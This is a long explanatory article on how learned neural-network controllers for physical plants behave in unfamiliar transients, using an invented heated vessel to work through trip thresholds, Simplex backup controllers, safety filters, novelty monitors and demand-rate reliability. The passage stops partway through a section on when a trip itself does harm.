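# Specifying and testing how learned controllers behave in transients they were not trained for

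## What is a learned controller, and what is a transient it was not trained for?

A controller is a device or program that keeps a physical system in a wanted condition by repeatedly adjusting it. A household thermostat is a simple example. Engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is a reactor, an aircraft or a patient on an insulin pump. Controller and plant form a feedback loop in which sensors measure the plant, the controller computes an action from the measurements, and an actuator such as a valve or a motor carries out the action. The loop then repeats, often many times a second. Nuclear plants rely heavily on proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes the action from the present error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change. Engineers tune these loops by hand for each plant (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025, *Agentic Physical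 AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*).

A learned controller is trained to map measurements to actions, usually with a neural network. Lee and colleagues date research on neural-network control of nuclear plants to at least the 1990s.

The running example is an invented plant, a heated vessel whose contents must stay at 300 °C and which is damaged at 350 °C. Its temperature can rise by at most 2 °C per second, so it takes at least 25 seconds to go from 300 °C to 350 °C. A learned controller reads the temperature and sets the cooling.

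### How a controller learns

There are two main ways to train a controller. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, often in a simulation of the plant, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts the program's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁, R₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the vessel, the reward might be higher the closer the temperature stays to 300 °C, with a heavy penalty above 340 °C.

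Engineers' safety requirements therefore enter through the reward. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, count this among the difficulties of the field. An engineer can more or less write down an acceptable error rate for a program that recognises objects in images, but a controller's safety and performance requirements must first be translated into rewards. Training also raises the average reward, and a policy can achieve an excellent average while handling very badly a disturbance that occurs in one training run out of ten thousand.

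The other way to train a controller is imitation learning. An expert, who may be a human operator or a slower program that engineers already trust, controls the plant while a computer records each measurement and the action that followed. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, fits a network to those pairs by supervised learning. A competent expert seldom lets an emergency develop, such as the vessel reaching 330 °C, so the records contain almost nothing about how to respond to one.

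Either way, the data tend to cluster around normal operation. A transient is the period after a disturbance or a command change, before the plant settles again. A rare or violent transient can take the plant well outside the conditions the data cover. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that a learned controller's behaviour is unconstrained outside its training conditions, and that a physical system should be expected to leave those conditions eventually.

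### Three ways to leave the training data

An out-of-distribution input is a measurement, or a sequence of measurements, of a kind that the training data did not contain. Suppose the vessel's training records run from 290 to 310 °C, and the temperature in them never changed faster than 0.2 °C per second.

The obvious case is a value outside the trained range, such as a reading of 325 °C. The network outputs a cooling command for any number it receives, but it was not trained to output a good one for this reading. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, explains that training rewards correct outputs only on the training data, so errors elsewhere are to be expected.

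Familiar values can also arrive in an unfamiliar order or at an unfamiliar speed. For example, the temperature might read 302, 304 and 306 °C in three successive seconds. Each value appears many times in the records, but never as part of such a fast climb. A network that receives only the current reading will respond to 306 °C as it would during a slow drift, opening the cooling just as gently. A network that also receives the recent history has an input unlike any in its training. Neither design ensures that the response will be quick enough.

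The plant itself may also have changed, as when a fouled pipe delivers half the cooling for the same valve position. Or a sensor may have failed, as when a thermometer works loose and keeps reading 300 °C while the vessel heats up. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a change in the plant's dynamics a semantic anomaly, and a change that affects only the readings a sensory anomaly. In both cases, individual readings may look normal for a while, even though the valve no longer has its usual effect or the thermometer no longer measures the vessel's temperature.

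These differences matter in practice because some unfamiliar inputs are much easier to notice than others. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a controller to land a simulated spacecraft, introduced nine kinds of fault, and measured how well eight detection programs distinguished faulty data from clean data. The score runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation).

| Fault in the simulated lander | Best detector's score |
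|---|---|
| All readings shifted and more widely spread | 0.997 |
| Familiar readings shuffled in time | 0.999 |
| Familiar readings arriving late | 0.697 |
| Every movement of the craft exaggerated | 0.927 |
| Movement exaggerated only when the main engine fires | 0.636 |

So an unfamiliar order is not always hard to detect. Shuffled readings are easier to detect because they jump about, whereas late readings form a smooth, plausible sequence that is out of date. The scores somewhat overstate how well the detectors would do in practice, since each row reports the best of the eight for that fault, and an operator would not know the fault in advance. They also come from a single game, with 20 test flights per fault. Mittag and colleagues inserted the late readings into records of completed flights, so the 0.697 measures detection and not how the craft would have flown on stale data.

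A claim that a controller is "robust to distribution shift" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the shift. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five things that can change: the starting state, how observations arise from the state, how the policy's actions are carried out, the plant's dynamics and the reward. Across published benchmarks and their own small experiments, the ranking of learning methods depended on which of these changed, and no method ranked first under all of them. For example, a vessel controller that copes with a reading of 325 °C may still not cope with a fouled pipe.

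### Why feedback makes a mistake worse

A controller's actions help determine its next inputs, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect the next. If a controller cools too little at 311 °C, the temperature may rise to 315 °C, which is further from the training data, so the network's next command is even less trustworthy. Researchers call this compounding error, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces it as far back as Pomerleau's 1988 work on imitation.

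*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard calculation of how a learned controller's mistakes can accumulate. Suppose a controller runs for T steps and chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert visited. At each step, it has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. That mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it may keep choosing wrongly for all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand, 100 unrelated predictions produce 0.1 mistakes on average, while the bound for a controller running for 100 steps is 10. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the number of mistakes does grow with the square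 of T.

Counting mistakes suits a controller that chooses among a few actions. A cooling valve can take any position, so a learned command is always slightly off, and the theoretical results are worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, for some plants, a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors in operation exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even though the effect of any disturbance on these plants quickly dies away on its own.

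The proof uses two plants, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy stabilises its own plant but would destabilise the other, and there are too few demonstrations to show which plant the learner is controlling. A learner that imitates the expert well therefore risks destabilising the plant. In a simulation of one such plant, sending no commands led to larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

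Plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's data spread widely enough around the normal path. Some more elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can also avoid it, at least on the plants built for the proof. These results show that good behaviour in the loop cannot be inferred from a low error on recorded data, but they do not show that imitation usually fails.

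*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) shows the same thing in a small simulation of a single joint that stiffens as it bends. Lippi trained a network on 150 samples of small motions, in which the stiffening hardly shows, and its error on those data was 0.0001. He then commanded large motions. The joint's movement diverged in 64 of 100 runs, even though a conventional controller was working alongside the network. In the other 36 runs, the average tracking error was 0.12, against 0.20 for the conventional controller alone. These results come from one toy plant, and a different one would give different proportions.

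Ross and colleagues also proposed the best-known remedy, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The half-trained controller runs the plant, the expert gives the right action for each situation that arose, and the engineers add those answers to the data and train again. After enough rounds, the expected mistakes can grow in proportion to T instead of T², provided the expert could recover from the controller's errors reasonably fast. But DAgger requires letting a half-trained controller take the plant into bad situations. For a reactor, that has to happen in a simulator, which produces only the transients its builders thought to include.

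*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that even if a controller copies the expert perfectly, random disturbances, an uncertain starting point or imperfect knowledge of the plant will shift its inputs away from the training data.

A state can be common in the training data and still lead out of it, whatever the controller does next. Kang compares this to a drone flying straight at a tree. At some moment the drone is still in clear air but can no longer turn in time, so its state is safe but irrecoverable. Suppose the vessel's records contain many moments at 309 °C with the temperature rising by 0.2 °C per second, and each time the cooling stopped the rise before 310 °C. If a fouled pipe now weakens the cooling so much that even a fully open valve cannot stop the rise in time, then from the same temperature and rate of rise, no command can keep the vessel within the trained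 range.

### Describing a response, and cutting it short

Control engineers have long had measures for how a plant behaves in a transient. For a change of command, Toronto Metropolitan University's *Step response specifications* defines maximum overshoot as the highest value reached minus the final steady value, and percent overshoot as that difference divided by the steady value. Settling time is how long the plant takes to come within 5% of the steady value, or 2% on a stricter convention, and stay there. If an operator raises the vessel's target from 290 to 300 °C and the temperature peaks at 306 °C before it settles at 300 °C, the maximum overshoot is 6 °C and the percent overshoot is 2%. Degrees are a better measure than percentages here, because percentages depend on where the Celsius scale puts its zero, and a band of 5% either side of 300 °C is 30 degrees wide.

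The target stays the same after a disturbance, so the natural measure is peak deviation, the plant's largest distance from the target. Suppose the target is 300 °C and the cooling pump falters. The temperature rises to 322 °C, but 80 seconds after the disturbance it is back within 3 °C of the target and stays there. The peak deviation is 22 °C and the settling time is 80 seconds.

A performance requirement is a testable statement of how the controlled plant must respond to a stated disturbance, including how far it may deviate and how soon it must recover. For example, a requirement for the vessel might be that if the cooling flow drops by a fifth within one second, the temperature must stay below 325 °C and return to within 3 °C of 300 °C in two minutes.

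A trip threshold is a fixed limit on a measured quantity. Crossing it shuts the plant down or takes control away from the controller, in order to bring the plant to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without harm. For the vessel, that means the heater is off and cooling is fully open. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require nuclear reactors to have protective settings at which automatic action will correct an abnormal situation before the plant exceeds a safety limit. The vessel's safety limit is 350 °C, so its trip threshold must be below that, by a margin that depends on how fast the temperature can rise and how fast the shutdown works.

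A trip threshold is defined without reference to the controller, and opinions differ on what this implies for safety. Some hold that a trip at a safe temperature makes the controller's behaviour irrelevant to safety. On this view, if a separate switch cuts the vessel's heater in time, the worst the network can cause at 325 °C is an unwanted shutdown, whatever it outputs. This position is attractive because, according to Bensalem and colleagues, it is hard to derive specifications for learned components or to verify large networks against them.

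The other side holds that engineers must specify the response itself and show that the controller meets the specification over a stated range of disturbances. A trip acts only when a quantity it measures crosses a set limit, and it helps only if there is a safe state to go to. Until the trip acts, the plant is run by a controller whose behaviour in the transient nobody has specified.

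## How do trips and monitors take control away from a learned controller?

A protective system takes over from a learned controller when a stated condition holds. The condition may depend on the plant's state, such as its temperature and heating rate, or on how closely the controller's inputs resemble its training data. A trip threshold is the simplest condition on the plant.

### Setting a trip threshold

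The invented vessel suffers damage at 350 °C, so its trip has to act early enough for the temperature to peak no higher than that. In the worst case the temperature is rising by 2 °C per second. The protective system needs 5 seconds to register the reading and cut the heater, and in that time the temperature rises by 10 °C. Heat stored in the heater and the walls then adds up to another 10 °C after the shutdown. The thermometer may also read as much as 3 °C too low. Subtracting all of this gives the threshold:

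350 − 10 − 10 − 3 = 327 °C

When the thermometer reads 327 °C, the true temperature is at most 330 °C. The heater is off by the time the true temperature reaches 340 °C, and the temperature peaks at 350 °C or lower. These limits hold whatever the learned controller commands, because the vessel cannot heat faster than 2 °C per second.

Nuclear engineers do the same kind of subtraction in named stages. They start from the safety limit, here 350 °C, and work back to an analytical limit, here 330 °C, which is the value at which the safety analysis assumes the trip begins. They then set the instrument's threshold below the analytical limit to allow for instrument uncertainty. This allowance usually combines several errors. If the errors are random and independent, engineers commonly take the square root of the sum of their squares, because the errors are unlikely to all reach their worst values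 together. If the vessel's sensor can be wrong by 2 °C, its electronics by 2 °C, and drift between calibrations adds 1 °C, the allowance is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3 °C and the threshold is 327 °C. Adding the errors instead would give an allowance of 5 °C and a threshold of 325 °C, which is the right answer if a single cause, such as a hot instrument cabinet, can push all three errors the same way.

In chemical and other process plants, engineers also use the process safety time, which is the time from the initiating failure to the harmful event if no protection acts. For the vessel it is 25 seconds. In the fastest transient, the true temperature passes 330 °C after 15 seconds and the heater is off after 20 seconds. A protective system that took 10 seconds to act would need a threshold of 317 °C. At that threshold, the pump fault described earlier would have shut the plant down, even though the controller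 brought the temperature back down after it peaked at 322 °C.

### Handing over to a backup controller

A fixed threshold must be set low enough for the fastest possible rise in temperature, so it shuts the plant down earlier than necessary when the rise is slower. If the vessel is heating by only 0.2 °C per second when the trip occurs at a true temperature of 330 °C, the delay adds 1 °C and the temperature peaks at about 331 °C, almost 20 °C below the limit. A trigger that also uses the rate of rise can leave the learned controller in control for longer.

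Suppose that once the heater is off, the rate of rise falls by 0.2 °C per second every second. A rise of 2 °C per second then takes 10 seconds to stop and adds 10 °C, as in the threshold calculation. Starting from any temperature T and rate of rise r, the temperature peaks at T + 5r + 2.5r², so a shutdown can still save the vessel if

T + 5r + 2.5r² ≤ 350.

The highest permissible temperature is 330 °C when the vessel is heating at 2 °C per second, 342.5 °C at 1 °C per second, and 348.9 °C at 0.2 °C per second, before any allowance for sensor error. The states that satisfy the inequality form the recoverable region, from which the protective action can still succeed. Outside this region, the vessel may still be undamaged, but the protective action can no longer save it.

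The vessel's formula assumes that the rate of rise does not increase during the 5-second delay. If the learned controller can still close the cooling valve during the delay, the rate may jump to 2 °C per second, and the permissible temperature drops back to 330 °C however slowly the vessel was heating before. Disconnecting the controller from the valve at once therefore helps, even if the heater takes another 5 seconds to switch off.

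The protective action need not be a shutdown. In the Simplex architecture, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, trace to their co-author Lui Sha, a backup controller takes over and keeps the plant under control. For the vessel, the backup might be a PID loop with cautious settings. At every control step:

1. The learned controller reads the measurements and proposes an action.
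2. The backup controller computes an action of its own.
3. A monitor checks whether the plant is about to leave the backup's recoverable region.
4. Decision logic sends the learned controller's action to the plant if the check passes, and the backup's action if it fails.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls such arrangements run-time assurance. The approach works with any main controller, including a human, and engineers can retrain or replace a network without redoing the safety proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same architecture for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models.

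A monitor can carry out its check in two ways. Engineers can work out the recoverable region in advance, as with the inequality above, so that the monitor only has to test whether the current state is inside it. This test is fast, but the region is hard to compute for a plant with many interacting variables, and the available methods tend to give a region much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup controller from the current state and check that the simulated plant stays within limits until it reaches a condition already known to be safe. That condition might be standing still for a car, or circling in clear air for an aeroplane, which cannot stop. The simulation is easier to set up for a complicated plant, but its errors grow the further ahead it runs.

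The decision logic also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it returns control as soon as the plant re-enters the region, the learned controller may push the plant straight out again, and the two controllers can alternate rapidly and wear out the valve. Hobbs and colleagues describe latched designs, which keep the backup in charge until the plant meets a separate condition, such as having followed the recovery path for a set time or having an operator's approval.

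If the safe region is too large, the monitor lets the learned controller reach states from which a backup controller cannot recover, and if it is too small, the monitor takes control away unnecessarily. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce unnecessary takeovers by using several backup controllers. They compute certified regions for each one in advance under different operating conditions, and the monitor assembles the region that applies at the moment.

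They tested the design on a wheeled robot following a path, first in simulation and then on hardware, where it shielded a controller trained by behaviour cloning. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is under 10% of the time between control commands. A safety calculation should use the worst case, which is about 150 times the average. The delay would hardly matter for the vessel, because its temperature can rise by less than 0.01 °C in 4 milliseconds. The 5 seconds for cutting the heater matter far more.

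A backup controller can also keep the plant within limits without bringing it back to normal by a given time. According to Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, existing methods for designing backup controllers set no deadline for recovery. Their method starts from a deadline and converts it into a minimum rate, γ, at which the deviation must shrink. Leaving aside a constant factor, the deviation after k steps is at most e^(−γk) times its initial value. To cut it to 2% in 60 one-second steps, γ must be at least ln(50)/60, or about 0.065, so the deviation has to shrink by a little over 6% every second. For the vessel, a deviation of 25 °C would fall to half a degree after a minute. The method then searches for the backup controller with the largest region in which this holds. It relies on a linear approximation of the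 plant near its normal operating point, which is likely to be least accurate in a violent transient.

Hobbs and colleagues claim that a correctly built run-time assurance mechanism keeps the system safe for all time, whatever the main controller does. This guarantee is proved for a model of the plant, and they warn that it fails if the real plant deviates significantly from that model. They also warn that the mechanism is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. They add that a monitor and a backup bring extra cost and more parts that can fail, and advise against them where a simple controller would do the job.

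### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best-known system of this kind in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. It entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor ordered him three times by radio to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It had been losing more than 900 feet a second on average, so even a short delay would have used up much of that height.

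Hobbs and colleagues describe Auto GCAS as a Simplex design that checks recoverability by simulation. Its only recovery manoeuvre is to roll to wings level and then pull up at 5 g. The computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the predicted path reaches the buffer, the computer starts the manoeuvre, which ends once the aircraft is clear.

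Most of the design effort they describe went into keeping the system from interfering with pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded from their choices that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which the aircraft would just scrape the ground. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The system's requirements therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

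The case shows that a simple, fixed recovery can save a fast vehicle whose controller has stopped working altogether. But terrain is an unusually easy hazard to handle, because it does not move and engineers can map it beforehand. It also helps that the same recovery works for almost any dive if it starts early enough.

### Correcting an action instead of switching

A safety filter leaves the learned controller connected and changes its command only as far as safety requires. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem, finding the permissible action closest to the one the controller proposed. Engineers define "permissible" with a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The action must satisfy

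dh/dt ≥ −k·h,

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and k is a positive constant. The plant may approach the edge, but only ever more slowly, and it may not cross.

A filter that has to keep the vessel below 325 °C might use h = 325 − T and k = 0.1 per second, which limits the temperature rise to 0.1 × (325 − T) degrees per second. At 305 °C the limit is 2 °C per second, which the vessel cannot exceed, so every command passes through unchanged. At 315 °C the limit is 1 °C per second. If the learned controller's command would let the temperature rise by 1.5 °C per second, the filter opens the cooling valve just far enough to reduce the rise to 1 °C per second. At 323 °C the limit is 0.2 °C per second. This simple version assumes that the cooling responds at once and is strong enough to hold the permitted rate. With a slow valve, h would have to include the rate of rise, as the recoverable region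 does.

The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outside users run programs remotely on a swarm of small robots, relies on such a filter. Its operators cannot inspect every program, so they treat each one as a black box and let the filter alter any command that would cause a collision. A filter can also protect the plant while a controller is still learning. It presumably also keeps dangerous states out of the training data, so the finished controller would have little experience of them.

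Researchers disagree about how smoothly filters behave. Hobbs and colleagues say filters remove the abrupt jumps that come with switching between controllers. Jäger and colleagues list rapid fluctuation as a drawback, because near the edge of the safe region a small change in the measurements can turn the correction on and off repeatedly. They add that for some plants the optimisation may have no solution, or may not finish before the next command is due, and that finding a valid h for a nonlinear plant with limited actuators is still an open problem. Switching to a backup avoids the optimisation but intervenes more abruptly.

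### Triggering on unfamiliar inputs

A learned controller may receive inputs unlike any in its training data while the plant is still far from every limit. A novelty monitor checks for such inputs at run time. Most monitors compute a score for each input and raise a flag when the score passes a threshold.

One common score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data, relative to how widely the data spread in each direction. Suppose the vessel's recorded temperatures average 300 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and their rates of change average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C per second. A reading of 306 °C is 1.5 standard deviations from the average, which is unremarkable. If the temperature is also rising by 2 °C per second, the rate is 20 standard deviations from its average. A monitor will flag this input immediately if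 it receives both values, but not if it receives only the temperature. Other monitors estimate how densely the training data are packed around a new input, and flag it if they are sparse there.

In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) compared four monitors on an electric motor. A network estimated the rotor's position from currents and voltages, and a conventional controller used the estimate. With heavy random noise on the inputs, the monitors flagged between 42% and 100% of samples, compared with at most 1% without noise. A constant offset was harder to detect. At the largest offset, the best monitor flagged about 65% of samples and the worst about 5%. When a change in the motor's load was still too small to call for an alarm, the least sensitive monitor flagged up to 35% of samples and the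 most sensitive up to 90%. Scholz and colleagues conclude that novelty detection alone may not be enough and recommend adding checks on the wider system. Their results somewhat overstate the monitors' performance, because they tuned each monitor's threshold separately for each type of disturbance.

Three of the four monitors also flagged about 3% of the samples before any offset was added. If a plant checks its inputs once a second, that is roughly 2,600 false flags a day. The plant could reduce false alarms by acting only on several flags in a row. If successive flags were independent, four in a row would occur by chance about once in two weeks. Successive readings from a real plant resemble each other, so false runs of four would occur more often than that, and waiting for the extra flags would delay the response.

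An unfamiliar input is also not always dangerous. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass in the simulation. The pole stayed up under many of the new settings, even though the motions looked nothing like the training data. A monitor that took control away at every unfamiliar motion would often have done so unnecessarily.

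### Predicting a violation instead

Lin and colleagues therefore monitor for danger directly. Their program predicts the plant's next few states and computes a robustness value, which measures by how much the predicted response satisfies the requirement (positive) or violates it (negative). If the vessel must stay below 325 °C and the program predicts a peak of 318 °C, the robustness value is 7 °C. The prediction may be wrong, especially in an unfamiliar transient, so the program needs a margin for error.

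Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing that margin. Engineers set aside, say, 99 past cases not used to train the predictor. For each case, they record how much the predicted robustness exceeded the true robustness, then sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 4 °C, the next error will be at most 4 °C with a probability of at least 90%. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the predicted robustness is below 4 °C. A predicted peak of 322 °C sets off the alarm because its robustness is only 3 °C, while a predicted peak of 318 °C does not.

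The 90% holds only if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, and a transient unlike anything in the records breaks this assumption. Adaptive conformal prediction drops it and adjusts the margin during operation. After each step, the program updates the failure rate δₜ that it uses for choosing the margin:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target failure rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, so each failure lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises δₜ by 0.0005.

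Over a long run, the share of failures, meaning steps where the margin is too small, approaches 10% however the data change. This guarantee is weak for a transient, because the proof allows the share to exceed 10% by up to 21/T after T steps. That is one percentage point for 2,100 steps but 84 points for the 25 one-second steps of the vessel's fastest transient, so the margin could be too small in 23 of the 25 steps without contradicting the theorem. Running the monitor for a long time beforehand does not solve this. A 10% failure rate allows thousands of failures in a day's 86,400 one-second steps, enough for the margin to be too small at every step of the few minutes when the plant is in trouble. In practice the margin should adapt faster than this worst case, because the program also adds each new error to its list.

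Lin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated cars. In one test, a small car drove down a hallway with five of its 21 distance measurements missing. In the other, a race car trained with one other vehicle on the track drove with five others. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor warned about, and precision is the share of warnings that were correct.

| Method | Hallway: recall | Hallway: precision | Race track: recall | Race track: precision |
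|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Conformal prediction | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Adaptive, with retrained predictor | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

The last row, which looks best, describes a monitor after Lin and colleagues had collected cases from the new conditions in which the predictor made large errors and trained additional predictors on them. The row above it is the relevant one for a transient that the plant is experiencing for the first time. In that row, the hallway monitor missed 44% of the violations. The race track monitor missed few, but almost half of its warnings were false. Both tests also gave the monitor exact information about the car's position and every obstacle, which a real monitor would not have.

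### How much time a novelty monitor leaves

Many monitors work on a sequence of measurements, so they need some data from the transient before they can respond. Suppose the vessel's novelty monitor needs 10 seconds of data. In the fastest transient, the temperature has reached 320 °C by then. A shutdown started at that point takes 5 seconds and is followed by the usual further rise, so the temperature peaks at 340 °C. That is safe, but the trip at 327 °C would have acted only 3.5 seconds after the monitor did. If the monitor acts only after four consecutive flags, one second apart, it acts at 13 seconds and 326 °C, half a second before the trip.

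The monitor gives more warning before a trip when the transient is slower. If the temperature rises by 0.5 °C per second, which is still more than twice the fastest rate in the training data, the vessel reaches 305 °C by the time the monitor has collected 10 seconds of data. The trip would not act for another 44 seconds. An operator could use that time to find the fault, and the backup controller could take over while the plant is still close to normal.

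An adaptive margin has its own delay. Lin and colleagues' method predicts five steps ahead, so it can measure a prediction's error only five steps later. With one-second steps, the vessel could heat up by 10 °C before the first error from the new transient widened the margin.

### When a trigger alone guarantees safety

The trip at 327 °C protects the vessel whatever the network does. None of the novelty monitors described here can guarantee that protection, because each misses some cases. The trip's guarantee holds only if the plant meets all four of its conditions.

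The protective system must be able to measure the danger. In the vessel, the thermometer measures the temperature that does the damage. In driving, what the sensor measures corresponds less closely to the danger. The safety layer that Bansal and colleagues build on detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a conventional, verifiable program. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x only if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. It may miss a low object far away, so the guarantee holds only up to a maximum speed.

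Engineers must also know the worst rate of change. If the vessel could in fact heat up by 3 °C per second, the same trip would start at a true temperature of 330 °C. The delay would add 15 °C and the rise after shutdown another 22.5 °C, so the temperature would peak at 367.5 °C, well past the point of damage.

The plant must be able to reach a safe state in time from any state in which the trigger might act. Bansal and colleagues state this condition as an assumption of their proof for a Simplex design. They assume that the plant starts in a set of states from which the safety layer always has a safe action that keeps the plant in the set. If the check on proposed actions also never passes an unsafe one, then every action that reaches the plant is safe, because it has either passed the check or come from the safety layer.

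Finally, the trigger must be independent of the learned controller. If each fails once in a thousand transients and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million. But if they share a thermometer, both fail when it works loose. The shutdown must also be independent, because a network that can switch the heater back on can undo the trip. Bansal and colleagues note that safety certification standards prohibit the safety layer from using unverified outputs of learned components, because faults could spread between them. They argue for relaxing this rule in some cases. Their safety layer uses lane positions from a learned program, on the grounds that lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's outputs.

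## When is a trip threshold not enough?

The vessel's trip at 327 °C prevents damage whatever the learned controller does, provided that the shutdown works, the thermometer is accurate and shutting down is harmless. Any of these conditions can fail, and a trip cannot prevent harm that occurs below its threshold. This section gives the five main arguments for also specifying the controller's response, with a reply to each.

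### How often the trip has to act

No shutdown system works every time. Suppose the vessel's shutdown fails once in every 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion on which it has to act, and that these failures have nothing to do with the learned controller. The number of damaging events per year is then roughly

demand rate × probability that the shutdown fails.

With one demand on the shutdown system every ten years, the vessel suffers damage once in 10,000 years on average. If a learned controller handles unfamiliar transients badly and the demand rate rises to one a year, the vessel suffers damage once in 1,000 years on average, even though the shutdown system has not changed.

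This multiplication overstates the risk when demands are frequent. Many failures of a protective system, such as a stuck relay, stay hidden until the next test or real demand. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) models them this way. Suppose the vessel's shutdown develops a hidden failure once in 500 years on average, and engineers test it every year. Each failure lasts half a year on average before a test reveals it, so the chance that the shutdown is broken at any given moment is 0.5/500, or 1 in 1,000 as before. At 100 demands a year, the multiplication predicts damage every ten years. But the shutdown breaks only once in 500 years on average, and each failure can damage the vessel only once, because the damage reveals it. The chipmaker Analog Devices gives the general rule that hazardous events cannot be more frequent than the dangerous undetected failures of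 the safety function.

A hidden failure does damage only if a demand arrives before the next test. If demands arrive at random d times a year, the test is annual, and λ is the number of hidden failures per year, the number of damaging events per year is

λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−d))/d].

With λ = 1/500, this gives:

| Demands per year | Damage according to the multiplication | Damage allowing for hidden failures |
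|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | once in 10,000 years | once in 10,300 years |
| 1 | once in 1,000 years | once in 1,360 years |
| 10 | once in 100 years | once in 560 years |
| 100 | once in 10 years | once in 505 years |

Raising the demand rate from 0.1 to 1 a year makes damage about 7.6 times as frequent, rather than ten times, and raising it from 10 to 100 hardly changes the frequency. The demand-rate argument is therefore strongest for plants whose trips seldom act, though the worst case in the table is still 20 times worse than the best. The levelling off depends on the type of failure. If a shutdown valve sticks at random on one stroke in a thousand, tests cannot find the fault beforehand, and simple multiplication gives the right damage frequency at any demand rate.

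Under IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, a system that faces at most one demand a year is in low-demand operation, and engineers rate it by its average probability of failing on demand. A system that faces more is in high-demand operation, and they rate it by its dangerous failures per hour. For low-demand operation, the IEC dictionary also requires that demands be no more than twice as frequent as tests. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) warns that rating a high-demand system by its probability of failing on demand can lead to over-engineering, for the reason the table shows.

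The standard's two measures also suggest a reply to the argument. If engineers design the trip for high-demand operation, its failure rate alone limits how often damage occurs, so they do not need to know how often the learned controller will get into trouble. To keep damage below once in 10,000 years, the vessel's shutdown could then have a hidden failure at most once in 10,000 years, so it would have to be 20 times as reliable as the one in the table. Otherwise, engineers must show that demands stay rare, which is a claim about the controller. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) points out that if a protective system is to face at most one demand a year, the plant and its control system together may fail dangerously at most once a year.

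### When the trip itself does harm

An aircraft in flight cannot shut down safely, because switching off the fly-by-wire computer that moves its control surfaces leaves it uncontrolled. According to the IEC guidance reproduced in Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, fly-by-wire systems operate continuously, and a dangerous failure leads to a hazard unless some other system intervenes.

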